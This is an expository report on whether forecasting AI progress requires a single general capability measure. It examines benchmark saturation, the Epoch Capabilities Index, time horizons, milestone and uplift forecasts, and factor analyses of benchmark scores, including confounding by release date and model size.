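# Does forecasting AI progress need a general measure of capability?

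## What a forecaster has to work with

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and by when. Research groups, the companies that build the systems and traders on prediction markets all do it. They care most about large language models, programs such as OpenAI's GPT-4 that learn from huge quantities of text and can then answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks on a computer. Test scores are the main evidence of how good these models are and how fast they are improving.

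AI models are given many tests, and a list of forty scores is awkward to extrapolate. So forecasters often sum up each model in one number, which they treat as a measure of its general capability, meaning a single quantity that would account for how well the model does across many different tasks. The usual defense, which this report calls the pragmatic argument, is that forecasting needs such a number, or at least goes better with one, and that this is reason enough to use it. Judging this argument takes some familiarity with the scores.

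### Benchmarks and how they run out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced one, known as MMLU, that soon became standard. Its 15,908 multiple-choice questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered them by hand from practice exams and other free online sources. Each question has four options, and a model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly.

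That percentage also depends on the test conditions. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI showed GPT-4 five solved examples before each MMLU question but ten before each question of HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. GPT-4 also had an advantage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because OpenAI had included part of that benchmark's practice material in the model's training data. Scores also change with the wording of the prompt, the software around the model and the amount of computation it may use for an answer.

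A benchmark score is informative only in the middle of its range. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a bad model and a terrible one both get 0% on a hard benchmark, while at the other end a very good model and an even better one both get 100%. If each question has four options, the floor is 25%, because guessing gets that much on average.

MMLU was at first too hard to register improvement in small models. In 2020 Hendrycks and colleagues tried it on four sizes of GPT-3, an ancestor of GPT-4. The three smaller versions scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, although the third had nearly five times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as the first. On HellaSwag and another easier test, even the smallest version scored well above chance, and scores rose fairly steadily with size. The largest GPT-3 reached 43.9% on MMLU, somewhat better than the 34.5%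 of untrained people hired online and far below the 89.8% that the test's creators estimated for experts.

MMLU scores then rose from 70.0% with GPT-3.5 to 86.4% with GPT-4 in March 2023. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the top score reached 88.7% with GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% with GPT-4.1 a year later, after which AI companies stopped reporting MMLU. Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts recheck 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.49% of the whole set contain errors, such as a wrong answer key or two right answers. The practical ceiling is therefore about 93%, which left little room for further gains. The errors also distorted model rankings in the worst-affected subjects. More than half of the virology questions they checked had errors, and when they left those out,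 one version of Meta's Llama model rose from 16th place to first.

MMLU has become saturated, meaning that the best models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 text benchmarks, defines saturation in much the same way. It reports that a benchmark's age and scale strongly predict saturation, and that keeping the test questions private does little to prevent it, though many people assume this protects a benchmark.

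MMLU took about five years to saturate, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate within months. Its example is Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor to MMLU, on which the best models gained 30 percentage points in one year.

### Why the table of scores is mostly empty

Once a benchmark saturates, people stop running it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, written so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from a company that tests models independently, lists GPT-3.5 at 30.6% and the leading model in September 2026 at 95.5%. The top eight models are within about two percentage points of one another, or about four questions. Vals AI has archived the test and no longer runs new models on it. There is equally little reason to spend money running a 2020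 model on a test designed to be hard for 2026 models.

So models have scores on the tests of their own time. The table below shows the scores of six OpenAI models on six benchmarks, in percent. GPT-3's score comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, and most of GPT-4's come from OpenAI. GPT-4's GPQA score comes from *ChatGLM* (2024), a report on a rival family of models that lists GPT-4 for comparison. GPT-4o's two scores come from Lee and Vals AI. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of 48 extremely hard mathematics problems, and the scores on it for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The bottom row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement of September 2026. An empty cell means these sources give no score, though somebody may have run the test.

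| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GPQA | FrontierMath Tier 4 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 43.9 | | | | | |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.4 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 35.7 | | |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 88.7 | | | 50.3 | | |
| GPT-5 Pro (2025) | | | | | 13 | |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (2026) | | | | | 38 | |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | | | | 96.0 | 97.6 | 57.9 |

GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra came out three and a half years apart, and the benchmark tables that OpenAI published for them have no test in common. (Both include a test called ARC, but GPT-4's was a set of school science questions and Astra's is a series of abstract puzzles.) Only the GPQA column has scores for both models. GPT-4's 35.7% is about ten points above guessing, and Astra's 96.0% is in the range where Vals AI gave up on the test. The scores leave no doubt that Astra is better, but they don't show by how much. They may not even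 cover the same questions, since the column in *ChatGLM* is headed only "GPQA" and OpenAI's score is for the Diamond subset. FrontierMath has a similar problem, because Astra's score is on a second version of the problem set.

Real collections of scores are sparser than this table. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks, but has only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores. About four in five are missing, even after excluding models with results on three benchmarks or fewer. Models like GPT-4o, which have scores on both, connect the older benchmarks to the newer ones.

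### Constructs, latent variables and indices

Anyone who calls GPT-6 Astra more capable than GPT-4 is making a claim that goes beyond the scores in the table. Capability in that sense is a construct, an attribute that people cannot observe directly and must infer from test scores. Schools and psychologists have long used constructs. A teacher, for example, infers a child's reading ability from which questions the child gets right.

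A latent variable is an unobserved quantity in a statistical model, which is a set of equations about data. An analyst estimates it from the data it is meant to explain, in this case the test scores of AI models. Ho and colleagues assign each AI model one such quantity and use a computer to find the values that best reproduce the 1,324 scores. The estimates are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, and neither is a score on any test.

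A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one published number per model. The most important one for this report is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI computes from 41 benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to measure broad ability rather than particular skills. The units are arbitrary, and only comparisons between models are meaningful. Epoch AI set the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive an ECI, and its ECI can shift slightly without any retesting because Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new scores arrive.

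Combining benchmarks into an index does not by itself prevent saturation. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an invented example on the ECI scale, in which one benchmark score places a future model at 161.6 ± 0.75. A score of 95% on the same benchmark would place it at 176 ± 4, because a nearly perfect score is consistent with a wide range of abilities.

### The summary numbers in use

Four kinds of number now do most of the summing up.

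- A capability index, such as the ECI, combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one figure.
- A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%.
- Pretraining loss is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before the later training that turns it into a useful assistant, so lower is better.
- Effective compute is the amount of computation that went into training a model, multiplied by a factor for how efficiently current algorithms use it.

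Time horizons are the easiest of these to picture. METR, a research group in Berkeley, estimates them mostly from programming tasks that it has also paid people to do. According to Lee, GPT-4 could manage tasks that take a human programmer 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, about 12 hours. The hardest tasks in METR's collection at that time took people around 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of them. When a test has too few difficult tasks for a model, the time horizon estimate becomes much more uncertain, whereas an MMLU score levels off near its maximum. METR's range for Opus 4.6 was 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 hours or to 20.

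This problem does not affect loss and effective compute in the same way. Measuring loss requires only a body of fresh text. Effective compute starts from the computation used in training, but it also needs an efficiency factor, which can be estimated from benchmark results. Epoch AI uses its own index-like scores to estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. By that estimate, a model trained today has about six times the effective compute of one trained a year ago with the same raw computation.

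### What counts as a forecast

Here, a forecast is a dated claim that people can later check, which rules out "AI will soon be much smarter." *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, meets this definition. The answer is the highest accuracy reported by December 31, 2026, and the rules cover what happens if Epoch AI replaces the problem set with one of comparable difficulty. In one snapshot of the market, traders thought a result between 60% and 80% was most likely and gave 90% or more a 4% chance. OpenAI's 97.6% for Astra falls in that top band, and because the question is about the highest score, lower scores reported before the deadline can't change that.

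Companies also forecast the performance of models they are still training. Shortly after OpenAI began the main training run for GPT-4, it predicted the model's final loss from much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The prediction was very close. OpenAI also registered predictions for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, after setting aside the 15 hardest and sorting the others into six groups by difficulty. These predictions were mostly accurate too, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. Outsiders learned of the predictions and the results from the same report, so they have only OpenAI's word that the predictions came first.

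Both of those forecasts are about something a person can measure directly. Others are about a summary number. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they extended that line to forecast a score of about 4.4 for October 2028. They also translated the score into a time horizon of 17-week tasks, with a range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The date is as definite as Manifold's, but the score will be harder to check. Somebody will have to compute it for new models, probably from new benchmarks, and then show that a unit in 2028 is the same size as a unit in 2025.

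## Deciding whether a forecast needs a general capability number

Checking a forecast like "4.4 by October 2028" will take a lot of work, which is worth doing only if forecasters need such a score or predict better with it. In the pragmatic argument, a general capability number has three uses: extrapolating past progress, comparing generations of models, and linking each benchmark to its replacement. The argument's premises differ slightly for each use.

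For extending past progress:

1. To extend a trend, a forecaster must measure the same thing over many years.
2. No single benchmark allows this, because models score near the bottom at first and near the maximum soon afterwards.
3. A general capability number keeps rising after any one benchmark saturates.
4. So a forecaster needs a general capability number to extend a long trend.

For comparing generations:

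1. To judge what the next generation of models will be like, a forecaster must know how much better this one is than the last.
2. Models released years apart often have no informative test in common, as with GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra.
3. Both models can have a general capability number, whichever tests they took.
4. So a forecaster needs that number to compare them.

For joining benchmarks:

1. A forecast that reaches beyond the life of today's benchmarks must cover tests that will replace them.
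2. Scores on an old test are evidence about a new one only if something accounts for performance on both.
3. General capability is that something.
4. So a forecaster needs a measure of it to get from the old test to the new one.

Epoch AI intended its index to serve all three purposes. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says the index will "track trends in capabilities over longer spans of time." It can compare models "even if they were never evaluated on the same benchmarks," and it stitches benchmarks together "to enable comparisons even as individual benchmarks become saturated."

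### The strong and weak versions

All three conclusions contain the word "needs." Taken literally, that is the strong version of the pragmatic argument, which says forecasting is impossible without a general capability number. The weak version is that forecasts are better with one. A single good forecast made without the number refutes the strong version, but only comparing predictions made with and without it can settle the weak one.

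People who build these numbers mostly argue for the weak version. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced time horizons and recommends them as a way to make benchmarks "more useful for forecasting." Ho and colleagues come closer to the strong version when they conclude that their scale allows forecasts of future capabilities "in a way that was not possible with individual benchmarks." But they also write that a single number can't really capture capabilities, and that they chose one for simplicity, to see whether the results would be informative.

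### Extending the trend of one benchmark

People often forecast scores on single benchmarks without a general measure of capability. Manifold's traders put odds on the best FrontierMath Tier 4 result of 2026. To do that, they needed past scores on the test and some idea of what the AI companies were about to release. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that if models' strengths differ a lot on a benchmark, it may be better to extrapolate that benchmark's own scores than to use their index. They think the index could still help to forecast an individual benchmark, especially if few models have been tested on it.

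This method stops working when the benchmark saturates. GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% on FrontierMath leaves almost nothing to predict. METR's time horizons have lasted longer, but they also come from one collection of tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure. Even while a trend lasts, the forecast depends heavily on which part of it the forecaster extends. When METR used only the data from 2024 and 2025, its estimated date for AI completing month-long tasks moved about two and a half years earlier.

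A forecast can also rely on a general notion of capability through its choice of benchmark. A forecaster who extends METR's time horizons to predict how much office work AI will do in 2029 assumes that progress on programming tasks goes along with progress elsewhere. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a critical essay, describes METR's hope as an "omnibenchmark", a measure for roughly any model on roughly any task. Used that way, a time horizon is a general capability number derived from one set of tasks. Someone who only wants to predict results on METR's tasks doesn't need to assume anything about progress elsewhere.

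### Tracking milestones in place of totals

Some critics would abandon general measures of capability altogether. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that no existing scale measures how large a step in capability is, and advises forecasters to "deflate to specifics, and argue in their native currency." To judge whether AI is a major cybersecurity risk, for instance, they could look at recorded attacks, insurance premiums, newly found software flaws and tests of hacking ability. They could then predict when particular things will happen without estimating how capable AI is overall.

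The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, already predicts milestones. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines one of them, the Automated Coder, as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This milestone needs no unit of capability, and it is much closer to what an employer or a government wants to know than a capability score of 4.4.

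But a milestone provides no trend. No model so far has been an Automated Coder, and that doesn't tell us whether the first one is one year away or ten. The forecaster has to find another measure that rises as models approach the milestone. The AI Futures Project first used METR's time horizons for this. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough.

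A long list of milestones is more informative, because some can be checked early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the early predictions of AI 2027, their detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027. They combined the quantitative results into one figure and concluded that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. The figure depends on how they combine the results. Averaging over categories of prediction gave 58% to 66%, while individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026 their estimate was about 75%, which would mean an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

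So a forecast made of separate milestones still ended up as a single number, with the usual problem of how to weight the parts. It isn't quite a capability number, since the predictions also covered things like public attention to AI. They didn't have to combine the results, but they wanted to know how fast AI was progressing overall, and they couldn't get that from a list of hits and misses.

### Measuring the speed-up of work, or revenue

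Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead now prefer to forecast when the Automated Coder will arrive from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume it doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the Automated Coder would arrive in spring 2028.

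That calculation doesn't include a capability index, but Lifland and colleagues used one to estimate the doubling time. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, a doubling time of about 2 months. The later survey followed Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was above the company's long-term trend on the ECI. Lifland and colleagues corrected for this by treating the model as if it had arrived when the trend would have predicted, which lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. With the other estimates unchanged, the correction moves the forecast for the Automated Coder from spring to late 2027. Kokotajlo uses a doubling time of 5 months, partly out of deference to colleagues who think the doubling is slower.

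Lifland and colleagues could have left out the index, but they might then have mistaken one unusually good model for a faster trend. A larger weakness of the method is that nobody knows the present uplift well. Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 4, while a METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2. METR thinks its result is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

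Revenue is easier to measure. A forecaster can extrapolate a company's sales, guess what sales would be once it had an Automated Coder, and find the date when the trend reaches that level. Lewis considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress because people already know why they matter. They understand a doubling of the unemployment rate without interpretation, unlike an ECI of 300. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how much computing power a company sets aside for customers. AI's effect on employment is still hard to detect, even though AI companies' revenue has grown roughly exponentially.

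*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explicitly uses the capability index, the ECI, to forecast revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. Extending the past revenue trend would miss the effect of a slowdown in data center construction, or of a speed-up from AI helping to build better AI. A model that first predicts capability and then revenue can include both. The weak version needs evidence that predicting capability first makes forecasts like this one more accurate.

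### Extending inputs, or asking experts

Forecasters can predict spending, chips and training computation without testing any models. These forecasts can estimate how large the biggest training run of 2028 will be or how much electricity it will need, but not what the resulting model will be able to do. To predict that, forecasters have to connect inputs to results, and they can use any measured result, including the score on one benchmark.

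A forecast that uses effective compute as an input still depends on a measure of capability, because researchers must decide when an older and a newer method have reached the same level in order to calculate the efficiency factor. Lifland and colleagues give this as one reason their website now shows the ECI by default instead of effective compute.

Expert surveys need no measurements. An expert can give a date for almost anything, including events for which there is no data, and can consider factors that no trend includes. But the answers are hard to check until the date arrives, and they depend on what the experts have been reading.

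Lifland, Halstead and colleagues sharply shortened their forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their largest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR based this partly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Progress on that index since October 2025 has been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate falls to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. The date is the forecasters' own judgment, but a general capability number was a large part of why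 they changed it.

The strong version is most plausible for questions like METR's about whether AI progress as a whole has sped up. It's hard to see how anyone could answer that without some way of adding up progress on different tasks. Lewis would reply that people should ask narrower questions. That may be right, but a government deciding whether to slow AI development probably wants an answer to the broad question.

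### A test that exists and a test that doesn't

Forecasters can forecast scores on a single benchmark using only its past scores. Suppose the best models scored 20%, 35% and 55% on a mathematics test in three successive years. Scores tend to follow an S-curve, rising slowly near the bottom, faster in the middle and slowly again near the top. Extending such a curve gives about 73% for next year. This forecast could be wrong, for instance because a company trains its models on similar problems.

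Now suppose a group of mathematicians plans to publish a harder test next spring, and the forecaster wants to predict the best score on it. The old scores aren't enough by themselves, since a model that gets 73% on the old test might get 60% on the new one, or 5%. The forecaster has to assume that whatever makes models good at the old test also helps with the new one, and then estimate how much harder the new one is.

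A capability scale makes this possible. In Ho and colleagues' formula, the expected score depends on the gap between a model's capability and the test's difficulty, and a gap of zero gives 50%. If both tests separate strong models from weak ones equally sharply, a model that scores 73% on the old test is about one unit above its difficulty. If the new test is two units harder, the model is one unit below its difficulty and should score about 27%. If the new test is three units harder, the model should score about 12%. The scale doesn't give the difficulty of a test that nobody has written, so the forecaster has to guess it or wait until a few models have taken the test.

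The shared quantity doesn't have to be general capability, either. For a mathematics test, a measure of mathematical ability may well work better. Epoch AI publishes separate versions of its index, the ECI, for mathematics and software engineering. In one of its examples, a model with a general ECI of 155 does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an ECI of 160. A forecast of that model's score on a mathematics test should therefore start from 160. A forecast can also use several numbers. The *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that rates each task's demands on 18 dimensions and profiles each model's abilities.

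Forecasters can also make a cruder prediction without measuring models. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, so a test published next spring will probably be saturated about three years later. This prediction relies on a pattern shared across tests, which depends on how hard people make their tests as well as on how fast models improve. It can't predict which model will do best.

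The strong version of the claim is therefore false for existing tests. For future tests, forecasters need something that carries over from one test to another, but it doesn't follow that this must be general capability.

### What the weak version has to show

A general capability number has to predict better than whatever a forecaster would otherwise use for the same question. For next year's score on an existing test, the alternative is that test's own trend. For a new mathematics test, it is a mathematics index, and for the Automated Coder, it is measured uplift. These alternatives also have to be independent of the general number. A revenue forecast fitted to the ECI can't be used to judge how well revenue predicts on its own, and experts who have just read METR's report are not an independent check on it.

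Ho and colleagues made one such comparison. Their index predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did, but the comparison covered only models that already existed. Better predictions than those benchmarks give for future models would be much stronger evidence.

The gain in accuracy also has to justify the extra work. Forecasters need someone to keep running enough models on enough of the same tests to keep them on a common scale, and then to translate ECI values back into scores or tasks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialized model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. That may not matter to a forecaster who wants a rough date for office automation, but it matters a great deal when predicting when AI will be able to break into a power grid, because a specialized model might do it first.

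## Checking whether benchmark scores fall on one dimension

A capability index can help predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Forecasters can check this with existing scores before they build an index. The usual measure is correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, about 0 when they are unrelated, and negative when models that are good at one test tend to be bad at the other.

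Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks this way, using only pairs where at least five models had taken both benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. So a model that is good at mathematics is usually also good at coding.

These correlations allow less accurate predictions than a reader might expect. If two tests have a correlation of r, predicting a model's score on one from its score on the other leaves an error √(1 − r²) times as large as guessing the average for every model. At a correlation of 0.7, the error is still 71% as large.

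### From correlations to components

Fifteen benchmarks have 105 correlations between them. Principal component analysis condenses them in four steps:

1. Subtract each benchmark's average from its scores and divide by their standard deviation, a measure of spread. Every benchmark now has a variance of 1, so five benchmarks have a total variance of 5.
2. Find the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model, with weights whose squares add up to 1. This is the first component.
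3. Among the weighted sums uncorrelated with the first, find the one that varies most. Continue until there are as many components as benchmarks.
4. Divide each component's variance, which statisticians call its eigenvalue, by the total. The result is the share of the variance that it explains.

With two benchmarks whose scores have correlation r, the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix are 1 + r and 1 − r. A correlation of 0.8 gives 1.8 and 0.2, so the first principal component explains 90% of the variance.

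Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analyzed 19 models that had scores on all of MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, HumanEval and MATH, a set of competition problems. The first eigenvalue was 4.50 out of 5, or 90% of the variance, and the second was 0.35. The first component weighted the five scores almost equally, so it is practically their average.

Factor analysis is closely related to component analysis, but it separates what benchmarks share from what is specific to each. It treats a score as a loading times a hidden factor, plus a remainder specific to that benchmark. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 predict a correlation of 0.72. When many of the real correlations are far from these products, one factor isn't enough. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large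 language model evaluations*, points out that component analysis in effect sets the remainders to zero. A benchmark's quirks, such as an odd answer format, then affect the estimates of capability.

In either method, the first factor is the single dimension that accounts for the largest part of the variation models share across benchmarks.

### How many dimensions to keep

Principal component analysis produces as many components as there are benchmarks, even if the scores are random, so analysts need a rule for deciding which to keep. The oldest, Kaiser's rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the component explains more variance than a single benchmark contributes. This rule keeps too many components, because random scores also produce eigenvalues above 1.

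Parallel analysis compares the real eigenvalues with those that chance would produce. The analyst shuffles each benchmark's scores among the models, separately for each benchmark, and recalculates the eigenvalues. After repeating this thousands of times, the analyst keeps only the components whose real eigenvalues exceed 95% of the shuffled ones.

For Krakauer's 19 models, the parallel analysis threshold for the first eigenvalue was 2.06, which means chance alone can produce a first component with about 41% of the variance. The actual first eigenvalue was 4.50, far above the threshold, while the second was 0.35, well below its threshold of 1.48. Krakauer therefore kept one component. Kaiser's rule and parallel analysis disagreed when Krakauer used six benchmarks, because the second eigenvalue was 1.49, enough for Kaiser's rule but below the parallel analysis threshold of 1.92. Only nine models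 had taken all six benchmarks.

### Why published counts run from one to eight

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, borrowed their methods from research on human intelligence. They started with 3,862 models from an online repository and kept 591, mostly by removing near-duplicates. The average correlation across 12 tests was 0.73, compared with a typical 0.45 to 0.50 for human intelligence tests, and a general factor explained 65.6% of the variance. But nine of the 12 tests were parts of MMLU, and three of those correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. Ilić and Gignac accept that such similar tests may have inflated the general factor. Even with these tests, they had to add a smaller factor for knowledge and reading to get an acceptable fit, although parallel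 analysis had indicated a single dimension.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, used more varied tasks, including some that measure how well a model predicts the next word of ordinary text. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modeling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The next-word tasks largely defined the language modeling factor, so it might not have appeared without them. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse. The three-factor model fit the data poorly, as one would expect with a sample of 29 language models.

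Both studies tested models that are now old. Burnell and colleagues studied GPT-3 and its contemporaries, and half the models in Ilić and Gignac's sample had about 7 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers still use their methods, but the number of dimensions each study found is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

The rule for deciding how many factors to keep makes at least as much difference. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) kept eight, using Kaiser's rule and a requirement that the factors together explain 85% of the variance. They named the factors after the tasks with the highest loadings, for example long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning, though the highest loading on the factor they call social and ethical judgment is only 0.38. They also kept the factors uncorrelated, which tends to spread what all the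 tasks have in common across several factors. The factors were stable, rotating by less than 14 degrees when 30% of the models were left out. That is a reason to expect the same eight again under the same rule, but not to think eight is the right number, and Maimon and colleagues don't claim that it is.

*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) chose the number of dimensions by hiding some of the scores, predicting them from the rest and keeping the number that gave the smallest error. Choosing by prediction error is a more natural rule for a forecaster. Two dimensions did best, and adding more made the predictions worse.

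The dimensions found also depend on which models are sampled. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a component analysis of benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance and had positive weights on all the leading benchmarks. The second was borderline in a parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tasks such as operating a computer and negative weights on video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models. This dimension would probably have been weaker or missing in a sample without them.

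Epoch AI also had to estimate missing scores from those of the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks have similar scores on others, so it may make the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

Larger samples also reveal weaker dimensions. With thousands of models, the eigenvalues expected by chance stay close to 1, so parallel analysis keeps factors it would reject in a sample of 19. This is probably one reason Kearns, with 4,395 models, kept five factors. By contrast, *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to ten popular benchmarks and kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

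| Study | Models | Tests | Rule | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then fit | 1, plus a smaller one |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Kaiser's rule and 85% of variance | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
| Epoch AI | Those with 8 or more scores | Benchmarks from 2023 on | Parallel analysis | 1, with a borderline second |
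| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* | 84 | 133 | Smallest prediction error | 2 |

### How release dates create a common factor

Suppose that proving theorems and translating Welsh are unrelated abilities, but AI companies improve both every year. A model's level at each is then its release date plus independent noise. If the release dates have a variance of 4 and each noise term has a variance of 1, each ability has a total variance of 5, and the two share only the 4 that comes from the date. Their correlation is therefore 4/5, or 0.8.

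Among models released on the same day, the date is constant, so the correlation is zero. Halving the release period reduces the date's variance from 4 to 1, and the correlation is then 0.5.

Parallel analysis can't detect this problem. Shuffling the scores breaks their connection with release dates as well as with each other, so the real scores will be far more strongly correlated than the shuffled ones. With enough models, the analysis would keep one dimension, which in this example is only the release date.

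An index would then be no more useful for prediction than a model's release date. Predicting a model's skill in Welsh from only its skill at proving theorems gives a typical error of 1.34, compared with 1 when predicting from only its release date. Averaging many such abilities into an index would cancel out the noise and leave only the release date, which anyone can look up.

Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. METR's time horizons, for instance, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order.

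One remedy is to remove the time trend. Krakauer fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzed how far each model was above or below it. Release date explained 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. With the trend removed, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but the average correlation was still 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one component. In the invented example, the correlation would have dropped to zero. Real benchmarks therefore seem to share something besides a rise over time, although some of the effect of release date would remain if progress didn't follow a straight line.

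Removing the part of the scores that moves with the date can also remove too much. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) notes that this part includes real progress.

The other remedy is to compare only models released around the same time. Krakauer did this with four benchmarks, leaving out GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that. Krakauer thinks the share fell because companies at first all trained larger models on more data, and later began to specialize, for example in models that reason at length before answering.

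That may be right, but the evidence is weak. Four models are too few for a parallel analysis of four tests, so the apparent second dimension in the last period could be due to chance. The period with the 92% figure was also about twice as long as the next one, so differences in release dates could have inflated that figure more. Correlations with older benchmarks such as MMLU also become less reliable as those benchmarks saturate.

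### Taking out model size

Model size can have the same effect as release date, since large models tend to beat small ones at most things. Kearns looked at the scores of open models, ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters, on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that includes detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation between scores on different parts was 0.64.

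For each part, Kearns fitted an S-curve that predicts a model's score from the logarithm of its parameter count, starting from the score expected from guessing. Kearns then correlated the differences between actual and predicted scores. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negatively correlated, so size accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remained. But parameter count is a rough measure of scale, because two models of the same size can be trained on very different amounts of text. Some of the remaining 0.48 may therefore also be due to scale.

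Kearns also built the structured capabilities model, which combines factor analysis with scaling laws. As in factor analysis, a few hidden capabilities produce the scores, and each test has its own error. The capabilities depend on model size, as in scaling laws, which predict performance from the resources used in training. An S-curve relates capabilities to scores.

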